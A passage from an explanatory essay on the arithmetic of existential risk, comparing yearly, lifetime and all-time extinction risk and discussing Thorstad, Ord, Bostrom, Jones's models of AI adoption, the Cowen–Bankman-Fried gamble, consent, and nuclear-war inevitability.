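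Contractualists can take future people's complaints into account, but this doesn't necessarily change the result. Suppose a person's complaint against an option is the number of extra years of life she can expect to lose under it, assuming an 80-year lifespan. Today's baby loses about 7.5 years under A and 3.1 under B, so her complaint against A is 4.4 years. A person born in two hundred years' time loses nothing under A and 3.1 years under B, so her complaint against B is only 3.1 years. If only the strongest complaint matters, B is the better choice. Millions of people in every later generation would have the same complaint against B, but on this view their number makes no difference.

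A much stricter lifetime limit would have the same weakness. A limit of 1% over 80 years allows a risk of about one in 8,000 a year. Over ten successive lifetimes the total risk comes to 9.6%, and over a hundred it comes to 63%. Nobody's own lifetime risk would ever exceed 1%, so nobody could complain that the limit had failed, and no generation would be responsible for more than the share it had accepted.

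People who would have lived after an extinction can't complain about it, because they would never exist. Some philosophers accept this consequence, holding that we have no moral reason to create happy people, only to treat existing people well. Thorstad (2023) cites Frick as a defender of this position. Someone who holds it can consistently accept a 1% risk of extinction per lifetime for ever, even though this makes extinction almost certain in the end. For them, extinction would be only as bad as the deaths of the last generation. Anyone who thinks it would be worse, because of everything that would never happen afterwards, needs a standard that covers more than one lifetime.

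### Counting for all time

Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb, which covers the whole future, is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome, meaning one that avoids existential catastrophe. Under this rule A is clearly better, because it offers a 90% chance of avoiding catastrophe for good and B offers none.

Every constant risk fails Bostrom's test, whether it is 10% a year or one in a million, because a risk that never falls is certain to cause a catastrophe eventually. Cutting the risk in option B from 0.1% a year to 0.01% would raise the expected length of the human future from 1,000 years to 10,000, but the total risk over all time would still be 100%. The all-time total is therefore useless for comparing policies that leave a constant risk. They have to be compared by another measure, such as the expected number of years or the total risk over some very long but finite period.

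The philosopher Toby Ord draws a more demanding conclusion in *The Precipice* (2020), arguing that humanity should aim for "existential security". In the online discussion of Thorstad's 2023 paper, *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he summarised this as getting the risk down and then keeping it down, and said that many who campaign on the subject neglect the second part. One strategy he suggests is a constitution for humanity, under which each generation would commit to staying within its own diminishing share of a finite risk budget.

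The shares have to diminish, because an endless series of equal shares would use up any budget. For example, if the total budget were a cumulative hazard of 0.2, which corresponds to an 18% risk over all time, the first century might use 0.1, the next 0.05, the next 0.025 and so on, and the sum would never exceed 0.2. The shares must also shrink fast enough. If the first century used 0.1 and the following centuries used a half of that amount, a third of it, a quarter of it and so on, the total risk would reach 62% after a million years and keep rising towards certainty.

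Ord's constitution would also have to bind people who had good reasons to reopen it. In the illustration, the first century uses half the budget and leaves half to all its successors. But if people reach the second century safely, the danger their ancestors ran is over, and they could ask why it should reduce their own allowance. If an 18% risk over the whole future was acceptable to their ancestors, they might say, it should be acceptable to them. They would then start again with a full budget and use another 0.1. Ten centuries that reasoned this way would run a total risk of 63%. An all-time limit that each generation applies afresh becomes a limit per generation and has the same weaknesses.

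### The risk that nature sets

Even a perfectly careful civilisation would face some danger from asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (2019), Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated how large that danger could be from how long humans have already survived. Fossils show that *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. If the yearly chance of natural extinction had been one in 87,000, the chance of lasting that long would have been about 10%. At one in 14,000, it would have been less than one in a million. They concluded that the yearly rate is almost certainly below one in 14,000 and probably below one in 87,000. The genus *Homo* goes back about two million years, and using that figure lowers the probable limit to one in 870,000.

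These are upper limits on the rate, and the true rate may be much lower. Estimates for mammals, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used as a check, range from about two extinctions per million species-years to far fewer.

They also tested how much an anthropic shadow could have biased their estimate, and found the effect small in most of their models. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few species that survived long enough to develop science would have done so unusually early, so their scientists would look back on a much shorter history than humans do. In their simplest model, the bias raises the limit of one in 87,000 by less than a factor of two. It could be severe only if science always takes a nearly fixed time to develop, which they consider implausible.

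Natural risk adds the same hazard to A and B, so the two totals still cross after about 105 years. Realistically, "no risk" in option A means no risk beyond the natural one. If the natural rate were as high as one in 87,000 a year, humanity could expect to last about 78,000 years under A, allowing for the 10% chance of an early end, and roughly 1,000 years under B.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reject the kind of threshold rule that would accept human-made risks if they are no larger than natural ones, partly because natural risks such as radon can be well worth reducing. The natural rate is still useful as a floor, because a policy on technology can't take the total risk below it without also protecting people from natural dangers. Option B's 0.1% is at least 87 times the probable natural rate for our species, and 870 times the limit for the genus, so someone who accepts B can't argue that it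 adds little to the danger humans have always lived with.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think that human-made risks are probably greater than natural ones. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. On those odds, even if only one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk of extinction that year would have been more than four times the researchers' most cautious upper limit on the yearly risk from natural causes.

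### Does the long total mislead?

Thorstad thinks that adding up risk over very long periods is also misleading, because it makes a huge improvement look tiny. His main example is a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people are alive on Earth at any given time for the next billion years, there are more than 10^16 lives to come. Reducing existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in 100 million, would then be worth at least 100 million lives on average.

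In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), a blog post that a forum user called Eevee reposted, Thorstad points out that the risk in Bostrom's calculation is the total over the whole billion years. Nobody can cut that total by one in 100 million unless humanity ends up with at least that much chance of lasting a billion years. A billion years is ten million centuries, so with a constant risk r per century:

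(1 − r)^10,000,000 = 1/100,000,000

This gives r of about 1.8 in a million. Thorstad's own figure of 1.6 in a million is slightly too strict, since it corresponds to a survival chance of one in nine million, but the error doesn't affect his argument. An online *Summary* of his paper gives the right order of magnitude in its main text, but its conclusion puts the required risk at one in 100 million per century, which would give humanity a 90% chance of lasting the billion years.

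Many people who work on existential risk believe it is now above 10% per century. Reducing it from 10% to 1.8 in a million would mean dividing it by about 54,000. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives a similar example, in which even a risk of 0.001% per thousand years would leave only about one chance in 22,000 of lasting a billion years.

Thorstad's complaint about the arithmetic is correct. When the total risk is already close to 100%, even a large fall in the yearly risk barely changes it. The cumulative hazard, by contrast, shows the full size of the improvement. At 10% per century, it comes to more than a million over the billion years, and it would have to fall to about 18.

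He also argues that the century is the better unit because present actions can affect the risk in this century and perhaps the next few, but are unlikely to predictably affect it in distant ones. This is a good reason to measure a policy's results per century, but a weaker reason to judge acceptability that way, since a choice like the one between A and B fixes the risk that later generations inherit.

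The replies to Thorstad focused on his assumption of a constant rate. Dan Keys, a commenter on the post, gave an example with two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. The overall chance is one in a million. People today could raise it by one in 100 million by raising the 1% to 1.01%. They wouldn't need to bring the risk in later centuries down to two in a million, because the 0.01% already accounts for that risk.

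Ord made the same point more generally in the discussion of the paper. He wrote that Bostrom's intervention doesn't have to make the future safe, because the calculation works with only a slender chance, perhaps one in a million, that the risk falls to a very low level for other reasons. He thinks such a low level is possible because the nautilus family has survived for about 500 million years. He also denied that Thorstad had found any mistakes, and argued that the paper had replaced one set of modelling assumptions with a more misleading one.

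If Ord's slender chance that a humanity that survives this century will last a billion years is one in a million, cutting this century's risk by a full percentage point adds one in 100 million to the overall chance of lasting that long. That is a demanding target, though far less so than a 54,000-fold reduction that lasts for ever. If the chance is one in a hundred, a cut of one ten-thousandth of a percentage point adds the same amount. Ord's reply therefore rebuts the claim that Bostrom's calculation needs an astronomical change, but the value of the calculation then depends on a probability that nobody has measured.

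Thorstad answered Keys that a constant rate could serve as a rough average if the risk doesn't vary much from century to century. Where it does vary, he said, the average overvalues the future, because a catastrophe that is likely to come early destroys more value than one that is equally likely to come at any time. He also complained that people in this debate are quick to build models and attach probabilities to them, when "assignments of probability are not arguments". Another commenter asked Ord, probably rightly, why he had said it would be more contentious to assume that the risk stays high.

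The same uncertainty applies to option A, whose advantage depends on the promise that the danger will end. Suppose the promise has only a one in ten chance of being true, and that otherwise a 0.1% yearly risk continues after the first decade. A then becomes safer than B after about 700 years instead of 105. After 10,000 years, the chance of survival is still 9% under A, compared with 0.005% under B. The doubt only makes A worse for someone who judges by a lifetime, but for someone who judges over all time, even a one in ten chance makes A far better. That person's choice therefore depends almost entirely on whether there is any good evidence for that chance.

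## If each year's gamble is worth taking, is the whole series?

Judging a risk by the year, by the lifetime or over all time leaves out the benefits of taking it, and an economist might object to that. People accept some risk of death every time they drive because they want to get somewhere. On this view, if each year with a dangerous technology brings benefits worth more than that year's expected loss, the whole series of years is worth having too. The total risk is large, but so is the total gain, and people have already agreed to accept one for the other.

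### When the total is only a price

Suppose the future is worth 100 units if nobody takes the gamble. Running a technology for one year carries a 1% chance of extinction and otherwise makes the future 2% better. The expected value after that year is 0.99 × 102, or 100.98, so the gamble is worth taking. Each further year multiplies the expected value by 1.0098, and after 50 years it is about 163, although the chance of extinction by then is 39.5%. Someone who accepted all 50 gambles can't then object to the 39.5% total, because each year's calculation already included a 1% chance of losing everything, and the objection would count the same loss twice.

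The reply works only if the loss counted for each gamble covers the whole future, including any gains from earlier gambles. A government that counted extinction as a loss of one year's national income would take bets that are far too dangerous, and adding up the risk over fifty years would be a good way to notice the mistake.

The gains must also keep pace with what is at stake. If each safe year adds a flat 2 units instead of 2%, the first year is still a good bet, but the potential loss grows as the future becomes more valuable. Once the future is worth 198 units, another year has an expected value of 0.99 × 200 = 198, so it adds nothing. People should stop at that point, after 49 years and a total risk of 39%.

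### Jones's stopping rule

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) works out such a stopping point for AI. Jones, a Stanford economist, supposes that running advanced AI for T years multiplies everyone's consumption by e^(gT), where g is 10% a year, about five times the usual American growth rate. The chance that humanity survives is e^(−δT), where δ is the hazard rate. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors keep their new standard of living for ever. T therefore measures how much AI is used, although Jones counts it in years.

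One more year of use raises consumption by the fraction g. It also brings a chance δ of losing everyone's life, so Jones needs to compare life with consumption. American officials value a life at about $10 million, which for a 40-year-old with 40 years left is $250,000 a year, or about six times average yearly consumption. He calls this ratio v. Another year of AI is worth it as long as g is greater than δ × v, which means that people should continue until

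v = g/δ

Population size and the discount rate don't affect the result, because each changes the gain and the loss in the same proportion. With growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, g/δ is 10. People should therefore run AI until they are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption instead of six.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption adds less welfare, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. At a coefficient of 1, known as log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare. For v to rise by 4, consumption must grow by a factor of e^4, or about 55, which takes 40 years at 10%. At a coefficient of 2, no amount of consumption could raise welfare more than a sixth above its present level. In that case v is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's, and it reaches 10 when c is only 1.57. The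 first four columns of the table give Jones's results for a 1% yearly risk, and the last two follow from his equations.

| Risk aversion | Years of use before stopping | Consumption compared with today | Total extinction risk | Gain in expected welfare | Years of use that would wipe out the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times | 33% | 12% | 95 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 1.4% | 10 |
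| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0.7% | 5 |

Even under log utility, people accept a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 12% rise in expected welfare. The last column matters because the rule assumes that somebody can switch the AI off at the right moment and keep the higher income. A society with a risk aversion of 2 should start only if it is sure of stopping within ten years. If its economy came to depend on the systems, or if rivals would carry on without it, the first year would commit it to many more. It would then have to judge the whole series before starting, because the year-by-year calculation would be misleading.

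At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, already below today's 6, so all three societies should stop at once. Jones says that both the 1% and the 2% are "completely made up", but under log utility the answer is extremely sensitive to the yearly risk. The acceptable total risk is 33% at a yearly risk of 1%, about 4% at 1.6%, and zero above 1.67%. Nobody can estimate the danger from AI that finely. Hinton's statements alone convert to yearly risks ranging from 0.3% to 1.1%.

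Lowering the yearly risk can also raise the total risk that people should accept, because they use AI for longer. At 0.5% a year, people with log utility should accept 140 years of use and a 50% chance of extinction, and as the yearly risk shrinks further the total approaches 63%. With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, however, the best total never exceeds about 5.4%, whatever the growth rate or the yearly risk, and at 3 it never exceeds about 2.9%. Someone with those preferences has something close to a limit on total risk, which comes from weighing gains against losses without choosing a period.

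The value of the coefficient therefore matters more than almost anything else in the model. Jones leans towards 2 or more, as much of economics does. With a coefficient of 1 or less, people should accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption, which he finds unappealing.

### Longer lives

Wealth is a weak reason to risk extinction once people are comfortable, but extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way. In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a one-time risk when people adopt AI and assumes that consumption would otherwise grow at 2% a year. If AI only raises growth to 10%, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2 and 1.9% at a risk aversion of 3. If AI also cuts the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy to 200 years, the limits rise to 29% and 26.5% respectively.

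Longer life accounts for most of the jump. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year in addition to mortality. Without AI, mortality is also 1% a year, so a steady flow of welfare is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.01), or 50 years of that welfare. If the death rate falls to 0.5%, it is worth 1/(0.01 + 0.005), or about 67 years. A 25% chance of losing those 67 years leaves an expected 50, so longer life alone justifies a risk of up to about 25%.

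Jones says that mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units", since either way a person dies. If an AI halved the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year but added a permanent 0.5% yearly risk of extinction, each person's chance of dying in any year would still be 1%, and in his equations nobody would be worse off. But humanity would face a 39% chance of extinction every century. Jones points out that his model treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance that everyone dies, and that many people feel the two are different. Anyone who shares that feeling should set a lower limit on extinction risk than his.

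Giving more weight to the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk in his results, depending on whether AI lengthens lives. If AI brings infinite wealth but no extra years of life, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, because an endless future is at stake. If AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. That figure depends partly on assuming a constant birth rate, which means that longer lives make the population grow faster for ever. With a fixed number of births each year, doubling the length of life justifies a risk of at most 50%. Even that limit applies to people who want as many happy years of life as possible and don't much mind whether their species lasts.

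### Paying for better odds

A gamble may be worth taking and still be a bad choice if people could cheaply improve the odds first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in the face of a mortality risk of about 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. He argues that spending 5% of GDP a year could be justified if the danger falls within the next two decades, depending on how well the spending works. He counts only the benefit to people now alive.

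In his fuller model, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, and people could remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk. He concludes that the best level of spending is 15.8% of GDP a year, or 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most of his simulations.

These shares are hard to reconcile with the assumptions. Spending a year's GDP would cut a 1% risk by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 to each person at $10 million a life, but it would cost each person about $85,000. The March 2025 draft appears to count the benefit of ten years of spending but only one year of lost income. The spending breaks even when the risk is about 3.4%, and at 10% the benefit is $250,000 for the same cost. The case for heavy spending is therefore good for someone who accepts Hinton's estimate.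 At 1%, it depends on either some concern for later generations or safety research that achieves more per dollar than Jones assumed.

In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), Jones makes the looser claim that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This claim is easier to defend because the first few billion dollars of research may well achieve far more than the average dollar.

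### Double or nothing

In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism* (Conversations with Tyler, 2022), the economist Tyler Cowen put a starker version of the expected-value argument to Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX at the time. Bankman-Fried agreed that he was a fairly pure utilitarian and said he felt very strongly that such a person should be risk-neutral about social welfare. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether he would play it and keep playing, double or nothing.

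Bankman-Fried first checked that the new Earth would be a real addition, since people might have colonised the other planet eventually anyway, and then accepted the hypothetical. Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead him into nonexistence, as in the St Petersburg paradox. In that paradox, a game has an infinite expected payoff, but hardly anyone would pay much to play it. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

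Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 2 × 0.51, or 1.02. After ten rounds the expected number is 1.22, but the chance that anything is left is 0.51^10, or about one in 840. The expected number is above 1 only because there would be 1,024 Earths in that case. After a hundred rounds the expected number is 7.2, and the chance of survival is less than one in 10^29.

For any fixed number of rounds, a risk-neutral player should prefer playing them all to not playing. But if the game has no last round, a player who always takes the next bet is certain to lose everything. The endless series is therefore the worst choice available, even though each bet in it is worth taking. Jones's societies avoid this because their gains shrink and they eventually stop, whereas Bankman-Fried's position gives no reason to stop at any round.

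A 1% yearly risk differs from Cowen's gamble mostly in speed. At 1% a year, the cumulative risk reaches 49% after 67 years, and welfare that grows by slightly more than 1% a year doubles in about the same time. A society that accepts this exchange indefinitely plays one round of Cowen's game about every 67 years.

### What it costs to refuse

Rejecting the game consistently is surprisingly hard. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. Each further exchange multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10^21 of living any longer.

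If each new ticket is better than the previous one, and if "better than" carries along a chain, then the last ticket is better than the first. Accepting that conclusion is the recklessness described earlier. People who reject it can deny that "better than" carries along a chain, so that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Or they can refuse to exchange one of the tickets for the next. Beckstead and Thomas call this refusal timidity, because it means passing up an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.

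Jones's societies with a risk aversion of 2 or 3 are timid in this sense. At a coefficient of 2, people a hundred times richer than today's Americans should refuse a 0.2% risk of extinction even in return for unlimited further wealth. That seems reasonable, because more money could do very little for them. Timidity is much harder to accept when the gamble could save other people's lives. If the value of saving lives also levels off, somebody must eventually refuse to save another trillion people because the attempt slightly increases the danger to those already safe. That decision could also depend on how many people exist in some distant place that it doesn't affect.

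The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel draws a different lesson from the paradox in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024). He argues that people can do without the theory, may sometimes violate it without being irrational, and can reject it when it leads to absurd results. This is sensible for the devil's fifty-thousandth ticket, but it helps less with AI. The risks under discussion are between about 1% and 50%, where people use expected values all the time. Only the size of the stakes is unusual, and it's hard to say how large they must be before the theory is supposed to fail.

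### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb for existential risk covers the whole future, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) assesses the gamble for people alive now. He compares building AI much smarter than people to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive is on course to die, but superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing.

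In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If superintelligence goes well, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, and stays there, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If x is the chance of disaster, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, x would have to be below a third.

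The 1,400-year life expectancy holds only if the danger ends once the launch succeeds. If running the systems and building their successors carried an extinction hazard of 1% a year, life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 93 years, and the limit would drop from 97% to 57%. At 0.1% a year, the limit would be 93%. It stays high in both cases because most of the danger falls after people with 40 years left would have died anyway, so they lose little from it.

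Bostrom also considers that people may value the thousandth year of life less than the fortieth. He remarks that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, and he uses a mild coefficient of risk aversion, 0.26, from research in health economics. This lowers the limit in the simple model only from 97% to about 93%. But someone with that coefficient would still accept a gamble that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately if the chance of winning was above about 60%. Most people would probably refuse that gamble at a 40% chance of death, so the true coefficient may well be higher.

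Bostrom mainly asks when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but some people die in the meantime. With a life expectancy of 40 years, the yearly chance of dying is about 2.5%. If the risk of a disastrous launch is 20% and research cuts it by a tenth each year, a year's delay lowers it by about two percentage points, which nearly offsets the chance of dying during that year. Long delays are best only when the initial risk is very high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow. Bostrom expects research to be most productive just after developers have the finished system to study, so he favours moving quickly until then and pausing for months or a few years before full deployment. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists ways a pause could backfire, such as driving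 the work to less careful countries or turning into a permanent ban.

### People who don't exist yet

Bostrom's calculation ignores everyone born later. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) looks at the same choice for humanity as a whole. The model does not count the ordinary deaths of individuals, so the only drawback to waiting is the background risk that another catastrophe strikes first. The best time to launch is when the yearly improvement in the odds of a safe launch has fallen to the level of that risk. The table compares the two approaches, assuming for illustration a background risk of 0.1% a year that a successful launch would end.

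| Yearly cut in the risk of a bad launch | For people now alive, launch at a risk of | Wait if the risk starts at 20% | For humanity's survival, launch at a risk of | Wait if the risk starts at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | 9% | 79 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 0.9% | 29 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 0.14% | 7 years |

In the middle row, someone who counts only living people would accept about twenty times as much risk to launch as someone who cares about humanity's survival. The table is consistent with two remarks by Binder, who was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and warned that selfish actors should be willing to take larger risks.

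Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that Bostrom's starting point settles his answer in advance. Jan Kulveit objected that existing people care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. They also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't endorse the restricted view all things considered, but that working out what one part of a complicated ethics implies is still useful. He also argued that governments act more as if they cared about current citizens than about all possible future people, since they spend far more on today's amenities than on preventing climate change. Another commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. That seems right, and it weakens the calculation even if only existing people count. If they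 strongly want humanity to continue, extinction is a loss to them over and above their own deaths. Bostrom had planned an analysis that counted future people, but he wrote in the introduction to the forum version that it "might never get done".

Other commenters pointed to outcomes the model leaves out. A few powerful people might use AI to hold everyone else in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Medicine might also extend life without superintelligence, and Bostrom agrees that this would make a longer wait worthwhile.

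### Who agrees to the operation

A patient who chooses surgery decides only for themselves, but launching a superintelligence would affect everyone. In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, which even he considers too much, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before a launch. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in exchange for a life of a thousand years, and thinks they would find the question absurd.

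In Bostrom's analysis, people who accepted all his figures would still disagree about when to launch. The old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should want an earlier launch than people who are young, healthy and well off. Jones finds a similar split by income. At a risk aversion of 2, someone with half of average American consumption should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while the average American should refuse anything above 1.7%. A majority vote would let one group impose its preferred risk on the other, and Häggström's proposal doesn't cover what the majority would owe to those who voted no.

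The wording of the question would matter too. In the flood-insurance experiments, people bought less cover when they saw only the yearly risk. Someone who agrees to a 1% chance of extinction this year has not agreed to 40 such years, which carry a total risk of 33%, and might well refuse if asked. To get meaningful consent, a government would have to state both the yearly and the total risk, and say who could stop the series and when.

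## How does the answer change if the danger is temporary?

A risk that stays at 1% a year adds up to 33% over forty years. If the danger fades instead, each year adds less than the one before, and the total may level off far below certainty even though some danger always remains. Whether the total levels off depends on how fast the risk falls.

### Falling fast enough

Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. If humanity faced that risk every century, it would have a 16% chance of surviving ten centuries, and the chance would keep falling towards zero after that.

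If the revolver gains one empty chamber every century, the risks run 1/6, 1/7, 1/8 and so on. The chance of surviving n rounds is 5/6 × 6/7 × 7/8 and so on, which cancels to 5/(n + 5). This falls more slowly than it would with a constant risk, but it still approaches zero. If the number of chambers instead doubles every century, the risk halves each time, and the chance of surviving every round forever is about 70%.

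| Centuries survived | Always six chambers | One more chamber each century | Twice as many chambers each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 58% | 63% | 73% |
| 10 | 16% | 33% | 70% |
| 100 | 1 in 83 million | 4.8% | 70% |
| All | 0 | 0 | 70% |

The revolvers in the last two columns both keep getting safer, but as with the shares of Ord's risk budget, long-run survival depends on the sum of the risks. The sum 1/6 + 1/12 + 1/24 + ... never exceeds 1/3, while 1/6 + 1/7 + 1/8 + ... eventually exceeds any number. In general, there is a chance of surviving indefinitely exactly when each period's risk is below one and the risks add up to a finite amount.

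The chance of surviving for all time is e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, so it is above zero only if H is finite. A period with risk r adds −ln(1 − r) to H, which is at least r, so H is infinite if the risks add up to infinity. If the risks have a finite sum, only a limited number of them can exceed one half, and the rest each add at most 1.4 times their risk. H is then finite too, as long as no single risk equals 1.

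The risk doesn't have to reach zero, or even fall in every period, for humanity to have a good chance of never suffering a catastrophe. If the risk rises for one century but the long-term trend is downward, the total goes up without making catastrophe certain. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes an example from Ord's book in which the risk starts at 1% and falls by a tenth each century. Over all future centuries, the risks add up to 10%, and the chance of never suffering a catastrophe is about 90.5%.

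A risk that stops falling can also be low enough if the future is finite. The same post supposes that the universe becomes uninhabitable in a trillion years. A constant risk of one in 100 trillion a year would then add up to only about 1%.

### The argument over nuclear war

In the 1980s, campaigners for a freeze on nuclear arsenals revived Snow's claim about certainty. One of them, Helen Caldicott, warned that the arms build-up would make nuclear war "a mathematical certainty", according to Nye's article in The Strategist.

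*On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War* (Hellman, 1985) describes the world as being in one of two states, armed defence or global war. The world entered global war in 1914 and 1939 and came back in 1918 and 1945, but Hellman argued that nobody should count on coming back after a nuclear war. Global war is then what mathematicians call an absorbing state, one that can be entered but never left. Hellman regarded this as a proof that the world is bound to end up there as long as the chance of entering it stays above zero, whether that chance is one in two, one in six hundred or "varies with time".

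The last part of that claim is wrong, as the revolver with doubling chambers shows. In *The Probability of Nuclear War*, Avenhaus, Fichtner and colleagues (1989) calculated how the eventual probability of war depends on how the yearly risk changes. If the yearly risk falls by a constant proportion every year, the eventual probability stays below one, whatever the starting probability. If the risk never falls, or if the proportion by which it falls shrinks at a constant rate, the eventual probability goes to one.

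When a small yearly risk falls by a fixed percentage each year, the yearly risks add up to the starting risk divided by that percentage. A 1% risk that falls by 20% a year adds up to 1/20, or 5%. If it falls by 5% a year, the yearly risks add up to 20%, and the chance that a catastrophe ever happens is 18%. If it falls by only 1% a year, that chance is 63%. Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, made the first of these calculations, and Nye quotes his answer of 5% for all time with approval.

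A yearly risk can keep falling and still make catastrophe almost certain in the long run, if the cuts shrink too quickly. Suppose governments reduce a 1% yearly risk by 20% in the first year, 10% in the second, 5% in the third and so on, halving the cut each time. The yearly risk never falls below about 0.65%, so the cumulative risk reaches 48% within a century and approaches 100% after that.

In 1985, Hellman claimed that no lower-risk strategy could save the world in the long run. That is correct only if the strategy is adopted once and then left unchanged. In a later essay, *Nuclear War*, he says that freezing arsenals, or halving them from 50,000 weapons to 25,000, would help but would not make war any less inevitable. That is correct if the risk settles at a new constant level.

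Garwin's condition is also more demanding than it looks. A yearly risk that starts at 1% and falls by a fifth each year has to reach about one in 80,000 after 30 years and one in 7 million after 50. A world with so little danger of nuclear war would look a lot like the "world beyond war" that Hellman said was the only way out.

Hellman could also reply that the risk has a floor, because people will always know how to build the weapons and would be under great pressure to do so in a war. If that knowledge kept the yearly risk from falling below one in 100,000, the floor alone would add up to nearly 10% over 10,000 years. This seems a fair objection to any promise that covers all time, but it doesn't matter much for the next few centuries.

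His 1985 paper has a third state, the world beyond war, which is also absorbing because people who reach it have given up war for good. He presents it as the one way to survive, but his diagram can also be used to calculate the chance of getting there. If each year brings a chance a of global war and a chance b of permanent peace, one of the two must happen eventually, and the chance that it is war is a/(a + b). If a and b are both 1%, the total risk of war is 50%. If b is 9% instead, the total is 10%. In the second case, the yearly risk stays at 1% for as long as the danger lasts, but the total is modest because the danger probably ends soon.

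### What a safer century is worth

The length of the danger also determines how much good it does to reduce the risk now. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, begins with a model that he credits to Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. He uses it again in *High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper. This Simple Model gives every century the same value v and the same risk r, and counts nothing after a catastrophe. The expected value of the future is then:

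v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

At a risk of 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

If each century carries the same risk r, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f and leaving later risks alone raises the chance of surviving the century by fr. If each century is worth v, survival is worth v for this century plus v(1 − r)/r for everything after it, or v/r in total. The expected gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on r. When the risk is 20%, cutting it by a tenth adds two percentage points to the chance of a future worth five centuries. When the risk is 2%, the same cut adds 0.2 points to the chance of a future worth fifty. Either way, the gain is a tenth of a century.

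So someone who thinks the danger is ten times greater has no more reason to reduce it by a tenth. If the cut is measured in percentage points, pessimists have less reason than optimists, because cutting the risk by a given number of points is worth a hundred times as much when the risk is 0.2% as when it is 20%. Many campaigners argue that existential risk is both very high and overwhelmingly important to reduce, but Thorstad argues that the first claim can undermine the second.

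He tries several ways to rescue the campaigners' case. If the risk is 20% per century, cutting it by a tenth in every future century is worth only five-ninths of a century, and cutting it by 90% for ever is worth 45 centuries. It helps more to assume that the value of each century grows linearly, so that the hundredth century from now is worth a hundred times the present one. A 10% cut in this century's risk is then worth half a century if the risk is 20%, and 500 centuries if it is 0.02%. But the cut is still worth far more to people who think the danger is small.

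### Two centuries of danger or fifty

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of civilisations that "safely pass through the time of perils" and others that perish. The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. In Thorstad's model the danger lasts for N centuries at risk r, and the post-peril risk afterwards is constant at a much lower rate, s. (He writes it as r with a subscript.) A cut of f in this century's risk is then worth:

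fv × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s

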